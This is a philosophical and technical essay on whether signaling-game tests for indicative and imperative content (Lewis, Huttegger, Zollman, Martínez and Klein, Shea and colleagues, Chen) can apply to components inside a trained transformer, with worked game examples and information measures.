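# Whether sender-receiver analysis applies to signals between components inside one trained network

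## Signaling games and the inside of a trained network

Sender-receiver analysis explains what a signal means by what its users do with it. It has three parts: a rule for producing the signal, a rule for responding to it, and a payoff that depends on whether the response suits the circumstances. Philosophers, biologists and economists have used it to study lantern codes, alarm calls, bee dances and advertising. A trained neural network also contains parts that pass numbers to one another, and even a small language model has tens of thousands of these parts. It is an open question whether their exchanges count as signaling in the same sense.

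The answer matters to researchers who try to read a network's internal states from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They often look for a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations whose strength at any moment is a single number. Suppose that one direction in a language model grows strong whenever a user asks for something harmful, and that the model refuses even harmless requests when a researcher artificially adds the pattern. These findings don't settle whether the direction is a belief-like state, such as "this request is harmful", or something closer to an order or an aim, such as "refuse". A belief that a request is harmful would also lead to refusals, and an order to refuse would also occur mostly when requests are harmful.

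This problem comes up in practice. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* looks for evaluative representations, internal states that function as preferences, in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google. It uses probing, which tests whether a simple formula fitted to the activations predicts the model's preferences, and steering, which tests whether adding a pattern to the activations changes the model's behavior. The paper notes that a probe that predicts preferences may have picked up descriptive features that happen to correlate with them, such as whether a task is a mathematics problem.

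Philosophers of signaling have their own tests for telling description from direction, and they built those tests on a very small game.

### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in his 1969 book *Convention*. One of his examples was Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming but must rely on Revere, who sees only the church tower, to organize the defense. One lantern means the army is coming by land, and two mean it is coming by sea.

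Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, strips this down to two states, two signals and two acts. Nature picks state 1 or state 2 by the flip of a fair coin. The sender observes the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver observes the signal, but not the state, and performs act 1 or act 2. Both players then get the same payoff, which depends only on how the act fits the state:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
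|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 1 |

A sender's rule assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's rule assigns an act to each signal. There are four of each:

- s1: send A in state 1 and B in state 2
- s2: send B in state 1 and A in state 2
- s3: always send A
- s4: always send B
- r1: do act 1 on A and act 2 on B
- r2: do act 2 on A and act 1 on B
- r3: always do act 1
- r4: always do act 2

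Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, gives the average payoff for every pairing:

| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| s2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| s3 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| s4 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairings, (s1, r1) and (s2, r2), earn the full payoff because the act is right in every state. Lewis called such a pairing a signaling system. Nothing in the game favors A over B as the signal for state 1, so swapping the signals in both rules turns either system into the other without changing the payoff. In this sense, the meaning of the signals is conventional.

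In a signaling system, neither player gains by changing its rule alone. Suppose they play s1 and r1. If the sender switches to s2, every act is wrong and the payoff drops to 0. If the sender switches to s3 or s4, the receiver does the same act every time and is right half the time. The receiver faces the same losses if it switches instead, as the first row of the table shows. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) gives the standard vocabulary. A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own rule, and the equilibrium is strict when any such change leaves that player worse off. Both signaling systems are strict equilibria. The four pairings in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal are also equilibria, but weak ones, because a player who deviates loses nothing.

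In the pairing (s1, r2), the sender separates the states perfectly and the receiver responds to every signal, but every act is wrong, so the payoff is zero. Skyrms points out that the signals still carry as much information about states and acts as they do in a signaling system. A probe that predicted the state from the signal would be perfectly accurate in both cases. Shea and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of content. A signal's informational content is the probabilities of the states given the signal, which depend only on how common the states are and on the sender's rule. A signal has functional content only where some selection process holds the sender's and receiver's rules at an equilibrium, and this content consists of the states that help explain why the rules persist. Probing a network measures something like informational content. To claim functional content for an activation,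 a researcher also has to know how its use contributed to success.

### From rational players to selection

Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally, share an interest and know a good deal about each other. No part of a neural network could be a player under those assumptions. Skyrms removed this obstacle in the 1990s by replacing rational choice with natural selection, and later with simple learning.

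In the evolutionary version, a large population of senders meets a large population of receivers. The share $p(A)$ of the population that follows some rule $A$ changes according to the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dp(A)}{dt} = p(A)\,[U(A) - \bar U],$$

where $U(A)$ is the average payoff to that rule and $\bar U$ the average payoff in the population. Rules that do better than average spread. Suppose for simplicity that senders use only s1 or s2 and receivers only r1 or r2. Let $y$ be the share of senders with s2 and $x$ the share of receivers with r2. A sender with s2 succeeds exactly when it meets a receiver with r2, so s2 earns $x$ on average and s1 earns $1-x$. Putting this into the equation gives

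$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(2x-1), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2y-1).$$

If more than half of the receivers use r2, s2 spreads among the senders. Once more than half of the senders use s2, r2 spreads among the receivers. From almost every starting mixture, the two populations end up in one of the two signaling systems, and the initial imbalance determines which.

Trial-and-error learning can also produce a signaling system, and it requires even less. In the model that Skyrms uses, the sender has an urn of balls for each state and the receiver has one for each signal. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state, and its color determines the signal. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal, and its color determines the act. After a success, each player adds a ball of the drawn color to the urn just used. After a failure, nothing changes. Neither player represents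 the other or the game. For two equally likely states, the process provably reaches a signaling system with probability one. However, Huttegger notes that with more states and signals, or with states that are not equally likely, an evolving population can reach mixtures of strategies that communicate only partly, though mutation would probably move the population away from them.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, treat evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation and rational choice as one family of processes, in which the sender's rule partly explains the receiver's and vice versa. These processes don't require minds or separate bodies. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, gives the standard example of signaling inside one animal. A frog's visual system enters a certain state when a small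 dark thing moves past, and its motor system responds to that state by shooting out the tongue. Natural selection shaped both mechanisms, and the state between them counts as a representation of prey.

Once the definition requires only rules, payoffs and a process that shapes the rules by their results, the parts of a trained network could count as senders and receivers, but this does not establish that they do. Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that a chain of causes is not by itself a sender-receiver system, and that people tend to see senders and receivers wherever something resembles a sign.

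### Why the plain game cannot tell a report from an order

In the signaling system (s1, r1), signal A occurs exactly when state 1 obtains and exactly when the receiver does act 1. An observer can translate it as "state 1 obtains" or as "do act 1", and nothing in the game favors either translation. The first translation gives the signal indicative content, about how things are, and the second gives it imperative content, about what to do. Huttegger concludes that signals in the plain game refer to pairs of a state and an act, and that the game has too little structure to separate the two. Lewis had already seen this and allowed for neutral signals alongside signals-that and signals-to. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes the meanings that evolve in such games as hybrids of assertions and directives. The tests philosophers have since proposed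 all add something to the game, such as discretion, which lets one side vary its response in light of other information.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) argued that the hybrid is a kind of representation in its own right. She starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the error is in the bag's contents when it is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls a representation directive when its function is to guide its users into bringing about what it represents. She calls it descriptive when its users can do their own job in the normal way only if what it represents is the case. A pushmi-pullyu representation, named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, is both at once.

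Millikan's central case is the call a hen gives when it finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has a directive content, "come here and eat". It helps the chicks only if food is there, so it also has a descriptive content, "there is food here". One sound carries both contents, and the chicks respond to it directly, without inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat.

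This is why Millikan denies that the call is just a description joined to a directive. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a representation of a goal, and a pure directive only by combining it with facts, so it needs machinery for combining them. An animal that uses only pushmi-pullyu representations doesn't need that machinery, so Millikan regards them as more primitive. The idea also applies to representations inside the head. Bees may mark the position of nectar on an inner map after watching another bee dance. If all a bee ever does with such a mark is fly to it, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation, however map-like it looks.

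That example is a reason for caution when interpreting activations. A state can track the environment closely without being purely descriptive, because that depends on how many different ways the rest of the system uses it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the tokens before it. This account follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

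At every token position the network keeps a list of numbers, 768 of them in the small version of the model GPT-2. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as a code for the token and its position. The network then applies a series of layers, which alternate between two types, attention layers and so-called MLP layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Nothing else happens in the stream itself, so it is a running sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that reaches a given layer at position $i$ as

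$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where the sum runs over all components in earlier layers and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added. A component here is any part of the network with weights of its own, weights being the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the network runs. A component that produces an activation is a writer, and a component whose weights respond to it is a reader. Both words are purely causal; whether a writer is also a sender is the point in dispute.

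An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which works on one position at a time. A neuron measures how strongly one direction is present in the stream, applies a fixed function to the result, and adds another direction to the stream in proportion to the function's output.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has two separable jobs. One set of weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, settles where the head copies from. It turns the vector at the current position into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and the vector at each available position $j$ into a key $k_j = W_K x_j$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share $A_{ij}$ of the head's attention that goes to position $j$, and the shares add up to one. Another set of weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, settles what the head copies. The head adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

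$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

In the induction head, a well-known type of attention head, where the head attends and what it copies are separate functions. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and copies that token as its prediction of the next one. A change in an upstream activation can therefore affect the head in two ways, by redirecting its attention or by altering what it copies.

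After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss measures the error as a single number, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, averaged over many examples. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.9 gives about 0.11. Later stages of training may score whole answers instead, but the score still applies to the network's output.

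For each weight in the network, gradient descent computes how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training is end-to-end when it adjusts all the weights together to lower a single loss.

A network with two weights shows how this ties a writer to its reader. The input $x$ is either +1 or −1, the writer computes the activation $h = ax$, the reader computes the output $y = bh$, and the correct output is $x$. The squared error is $(ab-1)^2$ for either input. Its slope with respect to the writer's weight $a$ is $2(ab-1)b$, so it depends on the reader's weight $b$. With both weights at 0.5, the slope is −0.75 for each, and a step of one tenth of the slope raises both to 0.575 and cuts the error from 0.56 to 0.45. Further steps bring the product $ab$ to 1 with both weights positive. If both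 weights start at −0.5, the same procedure ends with both negative. The outputs are the same in both cases, but the activation for any given input has the opposite sign. The two end points closely resemble the two signaling systems of Lewis's game.

### World-model content and goal content

Researchers who ask whether an internal state is belief-like or goal-like usually want to know what the network as a whole has inferred about its situation and what its outputs are for. World-model content is indicative content about the network's inputs or environment that remains usable under different goals. Goal content determines which outcomes the network's outputs are selected to bring about across different states of the world.

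In a network that plays chess, a state that indicates an attack on the queen has world-model content if the rest of the network could use it equally well to win, to lose on purpose or to comment on the game. A state has goal content if it directs the network's moves toward winning in whatever position comes up, so the moves themselves will vary a great deal. An internal instruction to move the queen has neither kind of content. It is imperative, but it specifies only one act and does not guide what the network does in the next position.

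So imperative content differs from goal content, and a test that finds one has not necessarily found the other. Ward (2026) reaches a similar view from the study of directive representations in minds and brains. Ward argues that such representations are useful in an explanation because they help show how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying conditions, and that a directive state must therefore be separable from any particular behavior. Ward adds that, by this standard, researchers should attribute content to directive states much more sparingly than they do.

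### What stands in the way, and what anyone has tried

Three features of trained networks make it doubtful that the signaling framework applies to them. All components are trained on one loss, so no component has a payoff of its own. Gradient descent adjusts senders and receivers together and calculates each one's adjustment using the other's current weights, whereas evolution and trial-and-error learning use only successes and failures. Finally, every later component can read what an earlier one adds to the residual stream, so an activation may have no single receiver whose response would determine its meaning.

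As of late 2026, no published study appears to have applied the tests for indicative and imperative content to the components of one trained network. The relevant work is spread across separate literatures. Philosophers such as Artiga, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith, have debated for years whether brains contain senders and receivers, using frogs and neurons as examples. Recent work on the distinction between indicatives and imperatives still concerns whole agents. For example, Chen (2025) uses simulations in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* to show that a sender and a receiver can learn a code in which one part of the message marks whether the rest is a report or an instruction.

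Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel, and Wang has measured from the weights alone how closely each writer in several models lines up with each possible reader. Wang uses the terms "sender" and "receiver" only in an analogy with radio stations, and does not specify states, acts or payoffs. Computer scientists also run Lewis-style games on neural networks, typically with one whole network as sender and another as receiver. In *Anaphoric Structure Emerges Between Neural Networks* (2023), for example, one network encodes a simple sentence meaning as a string of characters and a second network has to reconstruct the meaning. The closest link between signaling games and the inside of a network is a remark in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), which concerns receivers that respond to the separate parts of a message. It suggests that the simplest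 of these receivers might offer a point of contact with research on neural networks, and that a more elaborate one might be interpretable as a network with many hidden layers.

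## The tests for indicative and imperative signals and what they presuppose

Every signal in a signaling system has two candidate meanings. Franke explains in *Signal meaning* that, on Lewis's account, a signal's indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. The plain two-state game gives no reason to prefer either meaning, so a test has to use additional features, such as what else the receiver knows or how many states lead to the same signal.

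### Two cases for comparing the tests

Two invented cases show how far the tests agree. In both, a lookout sees an approaching predator and calls, and a second animal hears the call but cannot see the predator. Each animal gets a payoff of 1 if the second animal escapes in the right way, and 0 otherwise.

In the four-predators case, the predator is a leopard, a hyena, an eagle or a hawk, each with probability ¼. The lookout gives call A for a leopard or a hyena and call B for an eagle or a hawk. The receiver climbs a tree when it hears A and hides in a bush when it hears B, which are the right responses.

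In the four-escapes case, the predator is a leopard or an eagle, each with probability ½, and the lookout gives call A for the leopard and call B for the eagle. Only the receiver knows whether it is near trees or in open grass, and the two places are equally likely whichever predator is present. After call A, the receiver climbs if it is near trees and runs to a burrow if it is in the open. After call B, it shelters under branches if near trees and lies flat if in the open. Each act is right only for that combination of predator and place.

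The uncertainty in each case can be measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip, and two bits are the uncertainty about which of four equally likely things is true. For an observer who hears the calls but does not know where the receiver stands, the figures are:

| | Four predators | Four escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the state before the call | 2 bits | 1 bit |
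| Uncertainty about the state after the call | 1 bit | 0 |
| Uncertainty about the act before the call | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Uncertainty about the act after the call | 0 | 1 bit |

Intuitively, call A is more like the order "climb!" in the four-predators case and more like the report "leopard" in the four-escapes case.

### Lewis's test: discretion

In *Convention*, Lewis distinguished indicative from imperative signals by discretion, which is room to vary a response using information other than the state or signal in question. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith state his test, a signal is indicative if the receiver has substantial discretion and the sender does not, and imperative if the sender has more discretion.

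This also explains why anyone would send a bare report. The sender does not know what the receiver will do with it, but has reason to send it if the sender would accept whatever the receiver does given everything else the receiver knows. That condition holds only when the two want much the same things. Lewis dealt only with situations in which common interest "predominates", though he let their payoffs differ a little.

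To apply the test, an observer holds the signal fixed, changes the receiver's other information and sees whether the act changes. To check the sender, the observer holds the state fixed, changes the sender's other information and sees whether the signal changes. The test therefore presupposes that the observer can examine the sender's rule and the receiver's rule separately, and that at least one of the two has a second source of information.

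In the four-escapes case, the receiver passes this check and the lookout does not, because the lookout's call depends only on the predator, so call A is indicative. In the four-predators case, the lookout has a fixed call for each animal and the receiver has a fixed response to each call, so neither has discretion and the call is neutral. Under this test, using one signal for several states does not make it imperative. For the call to be imperative, the lookout would have to vary it with something besides the predator, such as whether the nearest trees are already full, while the receiver still responded to the call alone.

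### Huttegger's test: deliberation

Huttegger starts from a related idea in Lewis, that indicative and imperative signals differ in who has to deliberate. A signal is imperative if only the sender has to deliberate, and indicative if only the receiver does.

Huttegger defines deliberation as any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output, such as a decision. The mechanism need not be cognitive, so a cell that reacts in a particular way to several signals and to its surroundings would qualify. Taken literally, this definition covers every rule that turns an input into an output, so both players would always deliberate. In practice, Huttegger compares the two players. If one acquires and processes all the information, that player deliberates and the other does not.

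California ground squirrels, for example, seem to have one alarm call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "bird" call for a ground predator that is close and the "ground" call for a bird that is far away. Huttegger suggests that the calls differ in urgency. The "bird" call is imperative because the predator is close, so the caller has to judge the situation and the others must run for their holes at once. The "ground" call is indicative because the predator is far away, so the others have time to work out what to do.

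In the formal model, each player chooses whether to deliberate as well as what to send or do. In state 1, the payoff is 1 if the sender deliberates, the receiver does not, and the receiver does act 1. In state 2, it is 1 if the sender does not deliberate, the receiver does, and the receiver does act 2. Otherwise the payoff is 0. Each player has sixteen possible rules, and only two pairings of a sender rule with a receiver rule are strict equilibria. Both combine an imperative signal for state 1 with an indicative signal for state 2. In simulations, evolving populations always reached one of these two equilibria, each about half the time.

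In a second model, players who act correctly still earn ½ if the wrong one deliberates. This adds four strict equilibria, with an average payoff of ¾, in which the same player deliberates in both states. The player who deliberates can therefore differ from the one who ought to. Huttegger notes that the distinction between indicative and imperative becomes less important as the ½ rises toward 1. If the players earned the same whether or not either of them deliberated, the game would be a plain signaling game again and the distinction would lose its meaning. The test thus depends on payoffs for arrangements that successful players never use.

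Informally, the test matches intuition in both invented cases. In the four-predators case, the lookout does all the sorting, so call A is imperative. In the four-escapes case, the receiver has to combine the call with its own position, so call A is indicative. Applying the formal version would also require knowing what the animals lose when the wrong one deliberates, for instance through delay. If deliberation doesn't affect their payoff, the formal version doesn't classify the call as either.

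Franke objected to using deliberation as the criterion at all, arguing in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* that a formal model should use the criteria by which linguists distinguish types of clause across languages. Linguists in the field do not identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated. Chen replies that this objection has less force against a model that is also meant for animal signals. The philosopher Kevin Zollman raises a second objection. In Huttegger's best equilibria, each signal reveals both the state and the act perfectly, whereas Zollman holds that a report should reveal only the state and an order only the act.

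### Zollman's test: perfect information

Zollman (2011) built a game in which states and acts come apart. As Chen describes it, one sender faces two receivers and may send them different signals. The receivers have to do different things. In state 1, receiver 1 should do act 1 and receiver 2 should do act 2, and in state 2 they should swap. There is a single payoff, so the players have no conflict of interest. They can succeed in two ways:

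| | Assertive solution | Directive solution |
|---|---|---|
| Signals to receivers 1 and 2 in state 1 | A and A | A and B |
| Signals to receivers 1 and 2 in state 2 | B and B | B and A |
| Receiver 1's rule | act 1 on A, act 2 on B | act 1 on A, act 2 on B |
| Receiver 2's rule | act 2 on A, act 1 on B | act 1 on A, act 2 on B |

In the assertive solution, A occurs only in state 1, but it leads one receiver to do act 1 and the other to do act 2. In the directive solution, the sender uses A in both states, so A alone carries no information about the state, but whoever receives it does act 1. Zollman calls a signal indicative if it carries perfect information about the state but not the act, and imperative if it carries perfect information about the act but not the state.

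These results depend on averaging over the two receivers. In both solutions, receiver 1 gets A only in state 1 and always responds with act 1. An observer looking only at receiver 1 would see a plain signaling game in which A is still ambiguous. The same holds for receiver 2. To use the test, one must first decide which receivers get the same signal.

The invented cases have only one receiver, but the criterion still applies, and it classifies call A as imperative in the four-predators case and indicative in the four-escapes case. Because the test requires perfect information, occasional errors can stop it from classifying a signal. If the lookout in the four-escapes case mistook one leopard in a hundred for an eagle and one eagle in a hundred for a leopard, its calls would carry perfect information about neither the predator nor the act.

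### Martínez and Klein's test: comparing amounts of information

Comparing how indicative a signal is with how imperative it is avoids this problem. Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein made this comparison for signals inside an organism in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (2016), using a Lewis-style model to argue for the claim in the title. An itch shows how such an argument can work. Insects, rough wool and dry skin can all cause an itch, and scratching is a useful response to many of its causes, so an itch carries little information about its cause and a good deal about what to do.

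The comparison needs a measure of information. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, sets out the one that Skyrms uses. The information in signal $M$ in favor of state $S_i$ is

$$\log_2 P(S_i \mid M) - \log_2 P(S_i),$$

and the same formula, with acts in place of states, measures information about acts. In the four-predators case, call A raises the probability of a leopard from ¼ to ½, which is one bit, and it does the same for a hyena. It raises the probability of climbing from ½ to 1, which is also one bit. In the four-escapes case, it raises the probability of a leopard from ½ to 1 and the probability of climbing from ¼ to ½, so the result is again one bit each.

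By this measure both cases are ties. They differ in how much uncertainty remains after the call, or equivalently in the share of the uncertainty that the call removes. In the four-predators case, the call removes half of the uncertainty about the state and all of the uncertainty about the act, so it counts as imperative. In the four-escapes case, it removes all of the uncertainty about the state and half of the uncertainty about the act, so it counts as indicative. Anyone who applies the test has to say which quantity they are comparing, because the verdict can depend on it.

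The ties have a simple explanation. Averaged over all signals, the information that signals carry about states is

$$I(M;S) = H(M) - H(M \mid S),$$

where $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about which signal will occur and $H(M \mid S)$ is what remains of it once the state is known. The formula for acts is the same with $A$ in place of $S$. In both invented cases, someone who knew the predator could work out the call, and so could someone who knew the act. Both remainders are therefore zero, and both amounts equal the one bit in the call itself. Signals carry more information about acts than about states only if the act reveals the signal better than the state does. This can happen when the sender's choice depends on something outside the listed states, which is close to what Lewis meant by discretion on the sender's side.

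Like Zollman's criterion, the measure of remaining uncertainty has the weakness of depending on how finely one divides the states and acts. If one merges "leopard" and "hyena" into a single state, "ground predator", then call A in the four-predators case leaves no uncertainty about the state and is no longer imperative. The payoffs give no reason to keep the two apart, since the same act is right for both. Conversely, an observer can make a signal in Lewis's plain game look imperative by splitting each state into two that the sender doesn't distinguish. Shea and colleagues face a related difficulty, because they have no settled rule for merging two states that avoids turning every case in which a sender lumps states together into perfect signaling.

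These measures use only the probabilities of the states and the two players' rules, so they are easy to apply to a system whose purpose is unknown. For the same reason, they give the same result whether every act is right or every act is wrong. Martínez thinks leaving out payoffs is a mistake, because payoffs show what the sender and receiver have reason to communicate about.

### Functional content

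Payoffs are central to functional content, which Shea and colleagues tie to the states that help explain why selection preserves the players' rules. A signal has functional content only if the receiver responds to it differently than to at least one other signal.

To calculate it, one first finds the baseline $\bar v$, the average payoff when the receiver ignores all signals and always does whichever act is best on average. For each state $S_i$, let $v_i$ be the average payoff in that state when the receiver follows its rule for signal $M$. If sender and receiver have the same payoffs, the weight of the state is

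$$x_i = P(S_i \mid M)\,(v_i - \bar v) \quad \text{if } v_i > \bar v, \qquad x_i = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

The functional content of $M$ is the list of weights, each divided by the sum of all the weights so that the list adds up to one.

One of the paper's examples has three equally likely states and only two signals. The payoffs are:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
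| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sender uses signal A in states 1 and 2 and signal B in state 3. The receiver responds to A with act 1 and to B with act 3. Without signals, the receiver does best by always choosing act 3, which earns 4 on average. Act 1 beats that baseline in state 1, where it earns 7, but only equals it in state 2. The functional content of A is therefore "state 1", although the sender uses A just as often in state 2.

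The content can change even if the sender and receiver behave the same way. Suppose act 1 earned 5 instead of 4 in state 2. The baseline would still be 4, and the sender and receiver would still have no reason to change their rules. But the weights of states 1 and 2 would be 1.5 and 0.5, so the content would be 0.75 for state 1 and 0.25 for state 2. A record of the signals and acts is therefore not enough to determine the content.

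Under this definition, a signal can be false even where interests conflict. In another of the paper's examples, males advertise their quality to females with a costly display. High-quality males always display and low-quality males sometimes do, so that a displaying male is equally likely to be of either quality. The females accept half of the males that display. Both sides do better than their baseline only when the male is of high quality, so the content of the display is "high quality", and the display is false whenever a low-quality male gives it. When both sides gain in a state but by different amounts, Shea and colleagues use the smaller gain. If there is no state in which both gain, the signal has no shared functional content, though it can still have a separate content for each side.

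In the four-predators case, the baseline is ½ and call A always leads to a payoff of 1. Its content is ½ for the leopard and ½ for the hyena, or "leopard or hyena". The published formula does not include private information, such as the receiver's position in the four-escapes case. If the receiver may use its position with or without the calls, the baseline is again ½ and the content of call A is "leopard". Both contents describe the world, because the definition lists only states and so can never yield an order. The definition gives a signal's content if the signal is a report, but does not determine whether it is one. Shea and colleagues say in a note that Huttegger and Zollman's work may lead to a different notion of functional content, but they do not develop one.

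### Chen's criticism

"The door is closed" and "Close the door" concern the same state of affairs, and their grammar shows which is the report and which is the order. Chen argues that earlier signaling models capture neither feature. The signals in these models have no parts, so no part can mark the difference, and the models do not contain a report and an order about the same thing. In Huttegger's model, the indicative and imperative signals belong to different states, and in Zollman's, each solution contains only one kind of signal. Chen extends the criticism to Lewis, Franke, and Martínez and Klein. Chen does not include Shea and colleagues in this criticism, but the signals in their examples have no parts either.

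Chen's alternative is a game in which the state has three parts, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with two values. The sender sees $a$ and $b$, the receiver sees $c$, and the message has two parts. When $a$ has its first value, $b$ alone determines the right act, and when $a$ has its second value, the right act depends on $b$ and $c$ together. In the equilibria that interest Chen, one part of the message tracks $a$ and the other tracks $b$. The part that tracks $a$ marks which of two kinds of message the receiver has been sent. Chen counts a message as imperative if the receiver can simply act on it, and as indicative if the receiver has to combine it with $c$. The part that tracks $b$ means the same in both kinds of message.

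The game has eight equilibria of this kind and another sixteen in which the players do equally well but the parts of the message have no separate meanings. Of the simulated learners that reached an equilibrium of either kind, about a third reached one with a readable marker. So a code can work just as well without marking the difference.

Chen concedes that the marker might describe $a$, in which case every message in the game is a report. The reason for calling some of them orders is that the receiver needs no further information to act on them, so the argument again relies on something like Lewis's discretion. A marker would be useful evidence where it exists, but working out what it marks still requires another test.

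### What each test requires

All five approaches require separable rules, meaning that an observer can say what the sender does in each state and, independently, what the receiver does with each signal. In the table below, "behavior away from equilibrium" means what would happen if the players used different rules. Lewis and Zollman need this only to show that the actual rules are an equilibrium, while Huttegger's test and functional content also use it to classify or interpret the signal. Huttegger's account of how the rules arise involves evolution, but his classification doesn't depend on it.

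| | Discretion (Lewis) | Deliberation (Huttegger) | Perfect information (Zollman) | Amounts of information (Martínez and Klein) | Functional content (Shea and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other information on one side | Yes | Usually, as something to process | No | No | No |
| A payoff for each act-state pair | Yes | Yes, and for who deliberates | Only to show equilibrium | No | Yes |
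| Behavior away from equilibrium | Only to show equilibrium | Yes | Only to show equilibrium | No | Yes, for the baseline |
| A selection history | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Framed for common interest | Yes, if it predominates | Yes, with equal payoffs | Yes, with a single payoff | Measure ignores interests | No |
| Call A with four predators | Neutral | Imperative | Imperative | Tie, or imperative by share | "Leopard or hyena"; no verdict |
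| Call A with four escapes | Indicative | Indicative | Indicative | Tie, or indicative by share | "Leopard"; no verdict |

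## What counts as a sender, a receiver and a signal inside a network

All of these tests require someone to identify a sender and a receiver first. This is easy with two animals, because each has its own body and a call travels through the air between them. Inside a brain or a trained network, someone has to decide where the sender ends and the receiver begins.

### The individuation problem

Peter Godfrey-Smith raised this worry about neurons in a 2013 passage that Artiga quotes. The argument has five steps:

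1. A sender-receiver system consists of a part that produces a signal, the signal itself, and another part that responds to it.
2. Almost every neuron in a brain both responds to other neurons and affects further ones.
3. A single firing can therefore count as a signal, as the reception of an earlier signal or as the sending of a new one, depending on how an observer divides the web.
4. The wiring alone does not favor one division over another.
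5. In clear cases of signaling, the roles do not depend on the observer in this way.

Godfrey-Smith concludes that it is unclear whether neurons fit the framework. The passage leaves step 4 unstated, but the conclusion depends on it.

The choice of boundaries can change how the tests classify a signal. Suppose the four-escapes case takes place inside one animal. Unit 1 fires when the animal sees a leopard, and unit 2 fires whenever unit 1 does. When unit 2 fires, unit 3 uses information about the animal's position to start a climb if the animal is near trees, or a run to the burrow if it is in the open. If unit 2 is the receiver of unit 1's firing, neither side has discretion, and the firing is neutral by Lewis's test. If units 2 and 3 together are the receiver, the response varies with the animal's position, and the same firing is indicative.

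Planer and Godfrey-Smith deny that everything downstream of a signal is its receiver, or that everything upstream is its sender. Treating everything downstream as the receiver would avoid having to choose a particular one. But in a transformer, it would give all the activations in a layer the same receiver, the rest of the network, so it could not explain why two of them differ in meaning.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat being a sender-receiver system as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, two agents with their own agendas use a signal that takes little effort to produce, is easy to control and is passive, meaning it does nothing on its own. A case is marginal if the sender and receiver are not distinct parts, or if sender-receiver models cover only some of the factors that shape the situation. Hormones are fairly close to the clear cases. Neurons are further from them, because they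 generate new patterns of activity as well as passing on old ones.

The residual stream resembles a hormone more than a nerve in its passivity, since it only adds up what a transformer's components write to it. This makes a transformer a clearer case of sender-receiver signaling than a brain, but a more doubtful one in that its components do not have separate goals.

Some systems may have a sender or a receiver but not both. *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith, 2013) argues that the genome is a memory with a reader, the cell, but no sender. GPT-2's position vectors are a possible parallel. Attention heads read them, but no component computes them while the network runs, because training stored them in a fixed table.

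### Cao's conditions on a receiver

As Artiga explains, the account that the philosopher Rosa Cao gave in 2012 sets two conditions on the receiver but does not require a sender with a function of its own. The receiver must be competent, meaning that it can use the signals to obtain rewards from its environment, and flexible, meaning that the signal does not completely fix its response.

Cao argues that a single neuron is not competent to act on the outside world. Its environment consists of other neurons and the cells that support them. Even a large group of neurons in a sensory area usually can't move a muscle directly, because other neurons lie between the group and the muscle. The group can change the state of the brain, but what the animal then does depends on other parts. Cao concludes that only a system that connects external inputs to external outputs is fully competent, and in humans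 this is the whole cognitive system. Signaling between single neurons has at best a weak kind of meaning, even though a neuron's firing may correlate closely with events outside the body.

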